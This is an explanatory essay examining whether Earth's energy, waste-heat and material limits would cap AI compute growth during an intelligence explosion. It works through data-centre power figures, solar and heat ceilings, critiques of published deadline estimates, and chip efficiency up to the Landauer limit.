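# Energy and material limits on turning Earth's resources into AI computing hardware

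## What does it mean to say that Earth's resources limit AI growth?

Modern AI systems run on specialised computer chips, most of them in large data centres. Training a system takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, and serving it to users takes more. This calculation is usually called compute and is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. More compute requires more or better chips and the electricity to run them. Chip factories and power stations in turn need metals, silicon, fuel or sunlight, and land, all of which are finite on Earth.

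Some critics conclude from this that AI cannot grow forever, and a few conclude that it cannot grow explosively at all. They dispute the idea of a takeoff, a period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff need not be instant. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introductory text, uses "moderate takeoff" to mean that AI passes from below human level to above it relatively quickly, and gives an imagined example in which AI makes only modest gains for the first thirty years.

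### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this.

1. AI ability grows with compute.
2. Compute requires chips, and electricity to run them.
3. Chips and electricity require energy, materials and land.
4. Producers use the best sources first: the richest ores, the sunniest and windiest sites, the fuel that is easiest to reach.
5. So each further unit of compute costs more than the one before.
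6. Each further unit also adds less to AI ability than the one before.
7. In the end Earth cannot supply another unit at any price, and growth that depends on compute stops.

Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 6 does not follow from the steps above it, because it is a claim about AI rather than Earth. Even on a planet with unlimited copper, an AI model could gain less and less from extra calculation, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. Where steps 5 and 6 both hold, their effects multiply. If the next unit of compute costs twice as much as the last and adds half as much ability, a dollar spent on it buys a quarter of the improvement.

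*Exponentials vs the universe*, an essay by a self-described techno-optimist, defends a standard reply to step 5. People faced with a limit can often raise it, as fracking did for oil, or switch to a resource with a higher limit, such as sunlight. Step 4 can therefore be true of every resource while step 5 is false of compute. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on substitutes arriving in time, and engineers have much less time to find them when an industry doubles every few months than when it doubles every few decades.

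Step 1 has the biggest gap because AI also improves through factors other than compute, and some of those factors are not extracted from the Earth.

### The three loops and what they consume

In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI does the work of improving AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides that work into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training algorithms, better data and other improvements that need no new hardware. In the chip-design loop, they take over the research of firms such as the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories. The extra chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots.

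A loop can run without accelerating. According to Forethought, a loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes faster than the last. For chip production, the starting point is that twice as many robots can build twice as many things, "ignoring resource constraints". That omission matters here, and Forethought addresses it a few lines later. Scarce natural resources might take more and more work to extract, in which case doubling the robots would less than double the output. But Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

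The loops correspond to the factors in a simple identity:

**effective compute = power used × operations per joule × software efficiency**

A joule is a unit of energy and a watt is one joule per second, so multiplying power in watts by operations per joule gives operations per second. Software efficiency has no units. If the old program has an efficiency of 1, a program that gets the same result with half the calculation has an efficiency of 2. Effective compute therefore counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The chip-production loop raises the power used by adding chips and the electricity to run them, the chip-design loop raises operations per joule, and the software loop raises software efficiency.

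Take an invented company with one gigawatt of chips, a billion watts, that perform a trillion operations per joule.

| Change | Power used | Operations per joule | Software efficiency | Effective operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 gigawatt | 10¹² | 1 | 1 × 10²¹ |
| Twice the chips and power | 2 gigawatts | 10¹² | 1 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Chips twice as efficient | 1 gigawatt | 2 × 10¹² | 1 | 2 × 10²¹ |
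| Software twice as efficient | 1 gigawatt | 10¹² | 2 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| All of these | 2 gigawatts | 2 × 10¹² | 2 | 8 × 10²¹ |

Doubling power, chip efficiency or software efficiency has the same effect on effective compute, but the three require very different amounts of energy and material. Doubling the power takes another gigawatt of generation for as long as the machines run, and a second set of chips. Doubling the chips' efficiency takes no extra electricity, but it does require manufacturing replacements. Better software, once it exists, takes almost no extra energy or material, because the company can copy it onto the machines it already has. Even if the company could double its power only once, ten doublings of software efficiency would still multiply its effective compute by 1,024.

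Forethought very roughly estimates that effective compute could rise by 23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Making more chips with Earth-based energy accounts for only about 5 of these, and software, the most speculative part, accounts for about 12.

However, the identity is only arithmetic, and it makes the factors look more independent than they are. Testing new algorithms takes compute, and a new chip design can't be used until a factory can make it. So a shortage of power or chips could slow the other two factors. Nobody knows how strong that dependence would be with AI systems doing the research. *Energy requirements of the singularity*, a note on the energy use of different versions of the singularity, leaves the energy profile of an intelligence explosion open for a related reason. Reaching superintelligence might take a huge computational search, or it might depend more on smart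 insights.

### Ceiling, falling returns and timing

People who say that resources limit AI may mean one of three things. The first is that known physics sets a ceiling on the compute that a given stock of energy and matter can provide. The second is that returns fall well before that ceiling, making growth expensive and unrewarding while it is still possible. The third and boldest claim is that the ceiling or the falling returns arrive early enough to cap an AI takeoff.

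The existence of a ceiling is the easiest claim to support, because it follows more or less from physics. Earth intercepts a finite amount of sunlight and can get rid of a finite amount of heat. Showing that returns fall takes evidence from mining, energy economics and experiments on AI models. The claim about timing needs all of that plus an estimate of how much compute a takeoff would use, which nobody has measured.

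None of the three claims implies the others. A fuel tank has a ceiling but no falling returns, because its last litre is as easy to draw as its first. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has falling returns but no ceiling, because each term adds less than the one before, yet the total eventually passes any given number. A ceiling and falling returns could also both be real but matter only after AI had gone far past human ability.

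Faster growth reaches a resource limit sooner but doesn't lower it. Suppose the limit is 100,000 times today's compute. Reaching it takes about 17 doublings, which is 17 years at one doubling a year and a little over four years at one every three months. If the limit were ten times higher, the faster case would take only ten more months to reach it. Critics of exponential growth rightly emphasize that rapid doubling uses up any finite supply surprisingly soon. But compute would still grow 100,000-fold in those four years, which could be the whole of a takeoff.

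### Limits on the level and limits on the rate

A limit on the level of compute caps how much can run at once, while a limit on the rate caps how quickly that amount can grow. If compute on one planet doubles every month but can never exceed a thousand times its present level, it reaches that ceiling in about ten months, and the people living there would certainly call the growth an explosion. If compute on a second planet can rise a millionfold but doubles only every five years, it takes about a century to reach a ceiling a thousand times higher than the first planet's.

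The two kinds of limit also come from different sources. Sunlight caps the power that solar panels can deliver at any moment, but this year's panels don't reduce next year's sunlight. Copper ore is a stock that miners could dig out quickly or slowly, and only recycling can recover the metal after it is used. A chip factory takes years to build however much copper there is. Forethought's account centres on delays of this sort: about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring a new chip technology into factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build the factories themselves. Those figures describe present practice, and Forethought expects the delays might shorten during an intelligence explosion.

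A limit on the rate can rule out endless exponential growth even if the level is unlimited. *Energy requirements of the singularity* works through the extreme case of a civilisation that spreads outwards at a constant speed and consumes the matter it reaches. The surface of the expanding sphere, and therefore the rate at which it takes in new matter, grows with the square of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth. If the civilisation's energy use per kilogram rises faster than the square of time, it eventually runs out of mass. It cannot avoid this by speeding up, because nothing travels faster than light.

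A higher limit allows a higher top speed as well as more total progress, as Forethought points out, because an accelerating process has more room to accelerate. Forethought estimates that the theoretical maximum is roughly 100 times the recent pace, with the effective compute used in training doubling every day or so, but says that growth might reach a physical limit while still far below that pace.

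### How the argument developed

The argument that Earth's resources limit AI growth challenges an older idea, the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good does not mention energy, materials or factories in that passage. He did expect the machine to be very expensive, and proposed to consider its potential value for that reason, but a high price is not in itself a limit on growth. Good thought that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and declined to guess on what principles.

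In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from trends instead, saying that exponential progress surprises people because its early stages are so flat that they look like no trend at all. Others thought he had extended the curve too far. Michael Bess takes Kurzweil's claims literally in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books. If progress doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, and the intervals keep halving, they add up to 28 years, by which time progress would have doubled infinitely many times. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a Stanford course page, cites the physicist Theodore Modis for the alternative, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. It also cites Gordon Moore, who predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double regularly and said forty years later that this could not continue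 indefinitely.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, stated the resource objection most directly in *The Singularity*, IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report on the idea of runaway technological change. In Andy Ross's edited copy of the report, Hawkins says, "Exponential growth requires the exponential consumption of resources (matter, energy, and time)". He adds that there are always limits to this and no reason to think that intelligent machines would be different.

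The identity shows that this is true of power, but false of software and mostly false of chip efficiency. A thousand times more chips of the same kind need a thousand times more electricity. Hawkins's inclusion of time matters more than it first appears, because it brings in limits on how fast AI can grow as well as how far. But the existence of limits cannot establish his conclusion that there will be "no runaway growth in intelligence", because that is a claim about timing. He accepted that people would build machines more intelligent than humans and that this "might happen quickly". His case also rested on the view that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, not just from brain size or algorithms.

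The economist Robin Hanson took a more balanced view in the same special report. He said that growth slows when innovators exhaust the easy ideas and speeds up when a larger economy lets its members explore more ideas (quoted in Econlib, 2008). Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. Hanson thought that a transition like the agricultural or industrial revolution could cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month.

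Kurzweil had already addressed objections like Hawkins's. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he granted that physics limits computation but placed those limits far above existing machines. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it difficult to see past. He said he had never meant the word to suggest infinity. On that definition, a critic has to show that the limits are low, not just that they exist.

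The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in 2010 and considered what might block it: upper limits to intelligence, diminishing returns, and outside circumstances, such as disasters, that stop capable systems from doing the work. A shortage of energy or chips would fit among the circumstances, but it could also cause diminishing returns, and that possibility has drawn more attention since. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement results when an AI uses a gain in ability to improve itself. A simple example shows how much the outcome depends on the curve. If each improvement leads to half an improvement more, on average, the total, including the first, is two, and the process dies out. If each leads to nine-tenths of another, the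 total is ten. If each leads to one or more, the process continues until something else stops it.

David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind such an explosion lack adequate support, and that Chalmers's defence of them fails. His criticism does not depend on a planetary limit, because with low enough returns, self-improvement would slow to a stop while Earth still had plenty of energy and copper.

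## How much power could computers on Earth use?

Power is the part of effective compute that Earth limits most directly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of about 55 gigawatts. Both figures include data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

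Data centres' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, while world electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

AI-focused data centres used at most about 210 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, assuming that other data centres' use didn't fall. All data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and the IEA's growth figure for 2025 implies an increase of about 70. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% that year. If they accounted for the whole increase, they used about 140 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 210 in 2025.

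Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a lower figure, putting AI at 10–20% of data-centre electricity use. Applying the low end to 2024 and adding a year of 50% growth gives about 60 terawatt-hours for 2025. So AI probably drew between 7 and 24 gigawatts on average in 2025, though this range is rough because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

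Efficiency gains have not held down total power use so far. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take an AI hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple text query, and people are using AI more for all these things. An estimate of the ceiling should therefore assume that AI developers would use whatever power they could get.

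### The sunlight available

The IEA says data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. This implies that world electricity use averaged about 3.2 terawatts (3,200 gigawatts). Electricity is only part of the energy people use. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's total energy demand at 633 exajoules (633 billion billion joules) a year, an average of 20 terawatts.

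Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight and reflects 30% of it back into space, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. The air and clouds absorb some of the rest. A square metre of ground in a sunny place receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night. Places such as Siberia receive less, but if all 149 million square kilometres of land received that much, the total would be about 30,000 terawatts. Solar panels that converted a fifth of this to electricity would supply 6,000 terawatts, about 300 times the world's present energy use.

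| Quantity | Average power (terawatts) | Multiple of all data centres in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 | 1 |
| World electricity use | 3.2 | 57 |
| World energy use | 20 | 360 |
| Electricity from solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 110,000 |
| Sunlight falling on all land | 30,000 | 540,000 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 173,000 | 3 million |

Covering all land would include every farm, forest and city, so 6,000 terawatts is a theoretical upper limit for solar power on land. Panels on 1% of the land, an area slightly smaller than Mongolia, would supply 60 terawatts, three times humanity's total energy use. Floating panels at sea could add more.

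### Five orders of magnitude

Forethought estimates that making more chips with Earth-based energy could provide about five orders of magnitude of growth, based on multiplying two factors. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought suggests this share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. It also says Earth-based solar power could increase the economy's energy capture by around 3,000 times. The product is 300,000, which is closer to five and a half orders of magnitude than to five.

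The 3,000 figure looks ten times too high compared with the 300 above. Much of the gap depends on whether solar power is expressed as a multiple of total energy use or of electricity use. Total energy use is 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is 60,000 terawatts. This is twice the sunlight that falls on all the land, so the panels would have to extend across the oceans. If the figure is instead a multiple of electricity use, 3.2 terawatts, it comes to about 9,600 terawatts. Panels on land would have to capture about a third of the sunlight instead of a fifth, which is ambitious but physically possible.

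AI's share is a share of electricity, so the calculation should use the growth in electricity rather than in total energy. Most energy today comes from burning fuel, and most of that fuel is burned outside power stations. In a world that ran on solar panels, nearly all energy would start out as electricity, so a 300-fold rise in total energy would mean a nearly 1,900-fold rise in electricity.

It's easier to compare amounts of power than shares. Suppose AI gets 30% of the electricity and starts from 24 gigawatts, the top of the range for 2025.

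| Land under solar panels | Electricity (terawatts) | AI's 30% (terawatts) | Multiple of AI's 2025 power | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 18 | 750 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 600 | 180 | 7,500 | 3.9 |
| All | 6,000 | 1,800 | 75,000 | 4.9 |

Starting from 7 gigawatts instead would add about half an order of magnitude to each row. Forethought's estimate of five orders of magnitude is therefore about right, but only in the extreme case where people use all the land for solar panels. With a tenth of the land, there is room for about four orders of magnitude of growth, and with a hundredth, about three. Forethought sets aside regulation and other human constraints, and calls its essay a rough research note.

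AI's share of the electricity has little effect on these numbers. Raising it from 30% to 60% adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude. AI's recent growth has also used up little of the room for growth, since a year of 50% growth takes away less than 0.2 orders of magnitude. A shortage of materials for the panels could stop the build-out before it reaches the limit set by sunlight, and factory capacity limits how fast panels can be made.

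### One watt per square metre

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Fans and cooling water move the heat out of the building, but Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. A warmer surface radiates more, so Earth warms until the heat going out matches the heat coming in.

Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so adding one watt of heat per square metre would take 510 terawatts, about 25 times all present human energy use. This would eventually warm the surface by 0.8 °C, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases, assuming that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes about 3 °C of warming, a common central estimate. If the climate is a third more or less sensitive than this, the added heat would cause 1.1 °C or 0.5 °C of warming, respectively.

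Data centres are far below that level. Their 55 gigawatts, spread over the planet, come to about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre. Reaching 510 terawatts would take just over 13 doublings. If their power use kept growing at 2025's rate of 17%, it would double about every four and a half years and get there in just under 60 years.

The doublings after that matter much more. Each one doubles the extra heat, so three more would increase the warming from 0.8 °C to about 6.4 °C, if the response stayed proportional. Someone who thinks Earth could tolerate eight times as much heat as the most cautious climate scientist allows would therefore permit only three more doublings. Disagreement about how much heat is tolerable changes the number of possible doublings fairly little.

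How much heat a data centre adds also depends on where its power comes from. Using coal, gas, uranium or fusion fuel adds new heat to the planet, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity and discards the rest, so each watt of electricity comes with three watts of heat in total. If nuclear plants supplied the data centres, the added heat would reach one watt per square metre at 170 terawatts of electricity, about one and a half doublings sooner than from the data centres' heat alone.

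Burning fossil fuels releases heat once, but the resulting carbon dioxide traps heat for centuries. A build-out that ran on gas would therefore hit a climate limit long before its direct heat mattered. This concern is also much more immediate than waste heat, since the IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030.

Waste heat matters most with fusion, because fuel would not be scarce. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could release 15.8 trillion exajoules from the amount in the oceans. That energy would last 25 billion years at today's rate of use. If engineers can make fusion cheap, energy use on Earth will be limited by how much heat people will tolerate.

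### Solar panels and the colour of the ground

Solar power is different because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call solar and wind power for computing "thermodynamically safe", arguing that they only redirect heat already flowing through the system. This is roughly right for panels on dark ground, but panels are usually darker than what they cover.

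A desert that receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 30% of it turns the other 140 watts into heat. A solar panel that reflects only 10% absorbs 180 watts, converts 40 of them to electricity and releases the other 140 as heat in the desert. The electricity also becomes heat when a data centre elsewhere uses it, so in this example the panel raises the total heat from 140 to 180 watts, an increase equal to the electricity it supplies.

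Darker ground that reflects 15% already absorbs 170 watts when bare, so the same panel adds only 10 watts of heat for its 40 watts of electricity. The sea is darker still, and panels floating on it might add no heat. These simplified calculations slightly overstate the added heat, because the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light on its way out, but they show that the sunniest sites can be the worst for heat.

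If panels covered all land, the two examples would give 1,500 to 6,000 terawatts of extra heat, or 3 to 12 watts per square metre averaged over the planet. Under the same climate assumption, that would cause roughly 2 to 9 °C of warming. The full five orders of magnitude would therefore cause a very serious heat problem even if all the energy were solar. With panels on a tenth of the land, the warming would be 0.2 to 0.9 °C.

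Suppose that people accept one watt per square metre of extra heat and no more, and that AI again gets 30% of the electricity.

| Source of electricity | Extra heat per watt of electricity | Electricity (terawatts) | AI's 30% (terawatts) | Multiple of 24 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 3 watts | 170 | 51 | 2,100 |
| Panels on bright desert | 1 watt | 510 | 153 | 6,400 |
| Panels on darker ground | ¼ watt | 2,040 | 612 | 25,500 |

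The room for growth falls from about 4.9 orders of magnitude to between 3.3 and 4.4. The best case also needs panels on about a third of all land. Making other surfaces more reflective, for instance by painting roofs white, could restore some of that room, but offsetting hundreds of terawatts of heat this way would take an enormous area.

A heat limit still leaves AI a lot of room to grow. Power use could increase 2,100 times, or about 11 doublings, even without better chips or software. Better chips would allow more computing within the same heat limit.

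### From ordinary growth to the boiling point

The idea that waste heat limits growth is older than the AI boom and does not depend on it. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, cites an estimate by Tom Murphy, a professor at the University of California, San Diego. If energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, which is about tenfold every century, Earth would give off as much energy as the Sun in the year 3410.

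The Sun's surface is about 12,000 times larger than Earth's, so to radiate as much power as the Sun, Earth would have to emit about 12,000 times as much per square metre. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so Earth's surface would be about ten times hotter than the Sun's. Energy use on Earth must therefore stop growing well before it matches the Sun's output, whatever the energy source. At 2.3% growth a year, world energy use would reach 510 terawatts in about 140 years.

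Nachtrieb and Smith apply the same reasoning to AI. They define a "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat would raise Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, or 100 °C, the boiling point of water. The calculation has three steps:

1. Earth absorbs a certain power from the Sun, *P*, and at its starting temperature *T₀* it radiates the same amount.
2. At a higher temperature *T* it radiates *P* × (*T*/*T₀*)⁴, so the waste heat needed to keep it there is *P* × [(*T*/*T₀*)⁴ − 1].
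3. Dividing this by present energy use shows how many times over energy use must multiply. The natural logarithm of that number is *k*, and the time to the limit is *k*/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate.

Energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold to reach the boiling point, so *k* is 10. At 15% a year, the paper's figure for recent growth in AI's power demand, it would get there in 67 years. At 3% it would take 333 years, and at 1% it would take 1,000.

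The physics is simple, and the answer barely depends on its details. The paper's equations imply a starting temperature of 255 kelvin (−18 °C), which is what Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of about 15 °C, which is 33 degrees warmer, would shorten the deadline only from 67 years to 62.

Nachtrieb and Smith's choice of growth rate is a much bigger problem, because they apply the 15% rate for data centres to all 633 exajoules of the world's energy use, including cars, steel mills and home heating. They also say that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but that is the IEA's figure for all data centres. Their prediction that AI will use as much electricity as everything else by about 2050 allows for little growth in other uses. If those uses kept growing at the 2.9% a year that they report for electricity, AI would not catch up until the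 late 2050s.

The table shows how long it takes to reach each level of heat under their formula. The data-centre columns count only the heat from data centres, whose power use starts at 55 gigawatts and grows.

| Growth a year | All energy: 1 watt per m² | All energy: boiling point | Data centres: 1 watt per m² | Data centres: boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22 years | 67 years | 61 years | 106 years |
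| 3% | 108 years | 333 years | 304 years | 529 years |
| 1% | 324 years | 1,000 years | 913 years | 1,587 years |

Slower growth would delay reaching the limit but would not remove it. DSHR's Blog rightly calls the 67 years an upper bound for that growth rate, since Earth would become uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled. Counting only data centres would make the date later, but using one watt per square metre as the threshold would then bring it forward to about 61 years, so the two corrections happen to nearly cancel out. The blog also objects that the demand figure includes the energy for running data centres but not for building them. That seems to be a misreading, because the figure already includes all the world's energy use.

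Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow growth from 15%, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of good training data. Their simulation, however, mainly tests fuel supply rather than heat. It lets energy supply follow demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, even though their formula implies that Earth's surface would by then have been above boiling point for decades.

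They mainly conclude that any sustained growth in energy demand exhausts the available resources fairly soon, in a time inversely proportional to the growth rate. They add that if AI keeps driving up energy demand, the obvious next step is to build solar collection in space. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from that. This is a reason to check their calculations, which are mostly fine.

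A smoother version of the limit appears in Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*. Dolgonosov models the rate at which a civilisation produces knowledge, *v*, with the equation

d*v*/d*t* = *av*²(1 − *bv*) − *cv*

The *av*² term makes knowledge production accelerate, because old knowledge helps create new knowledge, and *cv* stands for losses such as ideas becoming obsolete. The coefficient *b* slows growth. Without losses, growth is explosive at first and then levels off when *v* reaches 1/*b*, which Dolgonosov calls a planetary barrier. He includes in *b* the planet's limited ability to shed heat, along with shortages of energy, materials, people and money. Because *b* combines all of these, the equation can describe the shape of a limit but cannot show how high the heat limit is.

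### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give by far the shortest deadline. They warn that heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years unless society changes course radically. They say that Earth is about 0.3 °C below 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as a tipping point. Warming the climate system by one degree takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining 0.3 °C would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate it would gain the required heat in about 6.5 years.

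The 6.5-year calculation does not include AI or its growth. It assumes that the energy imbalance stays constant, so the result would be the same if nobody built another data centre. Most of the yearly gain is sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, although Zhu and Zhu describe it as waste heat that Earth has failed to emit. They acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor".

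How minor is easy to work out. The electricity that data centres used in 2025 comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, or about one part in 12,500 of the yearly gain. Removing the heat of every data centre on Earth would extend the countdown by about four and a half hours. (Removing the carbon emissions of their power stations would help more.)

Zhu and Zhu also describe an "accelerationist" scenario in which AI's waste heat shortens the countdown to 4 or 5 years. They give no growth rate, but to use up the buffer in five years, AI would have to add about 200 terawatts of heat on average, ten times the power humanity now uses. Starting from 55 gigawatts, data-centre power would have to grow more than eightfold every year. The IEA expects it to double over the whole five years, which is far too slow for this scenario.

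The earlier paper by Zhu and Zhu makes the more defensible claim that, if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will become the main bottleneck "in the coming decades". It doesn't give a growth rate or heat limit either. Data centres would reach one watt per square metre in about six decades at 15% annual growth, which arguably counts as "the coming decades", but would take three centuries at 3%.

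Their heat capacity figure, 4.76 × 10²³ joules per °C, also shows how slowly a heat limit takes effect. If 510 terawatts of new heat appeared overnight, it would add 1.6 × 10²² joules in a year. That would cause about 0.03 °C of warming in that year, or somewhat more at first, since the top of the ocean warms before the rest. The full 0.8 °C would take decades or longer. The limit therefore applies much more strongly to power used permanently than to power used in a short burst. If a takeoff lasted only three or four years, the world could go far beyond one watt per square metre during it, and most of the warming would still come afterwards.

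Zhu and Zhu do not want AI development to stop. They argue that AI could remove more heat than it produces by making the rest of the economy less wasteful, and propose judging it by how many joules of other energy use each joule of computing eliminates. For example, they estimate that calculating the best routes for the world's 40,000 largest cargo ships takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while poor routes burn tens of thousands of extra tons of fuel.

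Some evidence supports this at today's scale. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if the barriers to adopting them disappear. That is about 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use, and about seven times the electricity that all data centres used in 2025. But the IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel out the whole saving. Zhu and Zhu also expect markets to use up much of what AI saves.

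The energy AI saves elsewhere per unit it uses has to fall as AI grows, because there is only so much waste to cut. Even if AI eliminated all other human energy use, it would free up about 20 terawatts, which is 4% of the heat needed to add one watt per square metre across Earth's surface.

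## How much computing can a joule of energy buy?

The amount of computing that a given supply of power can support depends on how many operations chips perform per joule. Computers' energy efficiency doubled about every year and a half from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, according to estimates in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023).

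### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip calculates by turning transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, on and off. Each change charges or discharges a transistor and its attached wires, and an ordinary chip turns nearly all the energy this uses into heat. Ho and colleagues give rough energy figures for modern chips, shown here in femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule).

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
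|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One arithmetic step on 16-bit numbers | 150 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |

Moving data can use far more energy than calculating with it. Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, over 500 times as much as one arithmetic step. Chips are efficient only when they reuse each number many times after fetching it.

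Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it uses in proportion to the square of its width, but hardly changes the energy needed to charge a millimetre of wire. By 2004, wires accounted for about half of chips' switching energy. Transistors also leak current while idle. With an older transistor design, a chip with 80 billion transistors would lose about 520 watts to leakage. Newer fin-shaped transistors cut that to about a hundredth of a watt.

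The rest of the data centre uses power too. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) allows 2.17 kilowatts of grid power for each of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Nvidia rates at about 1 kilowatt. Cooling, networking, other processors and losses in power supplies take the remainder. Eliminating all of this overhead would only about double the computing per joule, so any larger gain has to come from the chips.

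### The efficiency of current chips

Efficiency figures mean little without the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number, because arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy. Nvidia's ratings for its main AI chips imply the following efficiencies at 16 bits.

| Chip | Year | Operations per second | Power (watts) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 300 | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |
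| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 400 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 700 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 2.25 × 10¹² |

Efficiency rose 5.4-fold in seven years, or 27% a year, doubling about every 2.9 years. These are peak figures, and real programs usually get much less out of a chip.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster rate. Its trend, fitted to the best chip of each year from 2007 to 2025, has 16-bit operations per watt growing 55% a year. But this includes a one-time jump in 2016 and 2017, when Nvidia added 16-bit hardware and then Tensor Cores, circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications that AI relies on. These additions raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Without them, the trend would be nearer 37% a year.

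Memory has improved more slowly. The data a chip can exchange with its memory per second, for each watt, grew only 19% a year over the same period. For programs that spend most of their time fetching data, peak arithmetic figures overstate the progress.

Switching to shorter numbers has also increased efficiency. The B200 performs about 4.5 × 10¹² operations per joule at 8 bits and 9 × 10¹² at 4 bits. Forethought uses 10¹³ operations per joule as today's efficiency, which is close to the B200's 4-bit rating, but doesn't name a chip or a precision.

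### The Landauer limit

In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. This limits the efficiency of any computer that erases bits.

1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in. The drop is *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
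2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, that takes *kT* ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
3. One joule therefore pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
4. An arithmetic step on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results.
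5. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
6. That is 3 million times today's 10¹³, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

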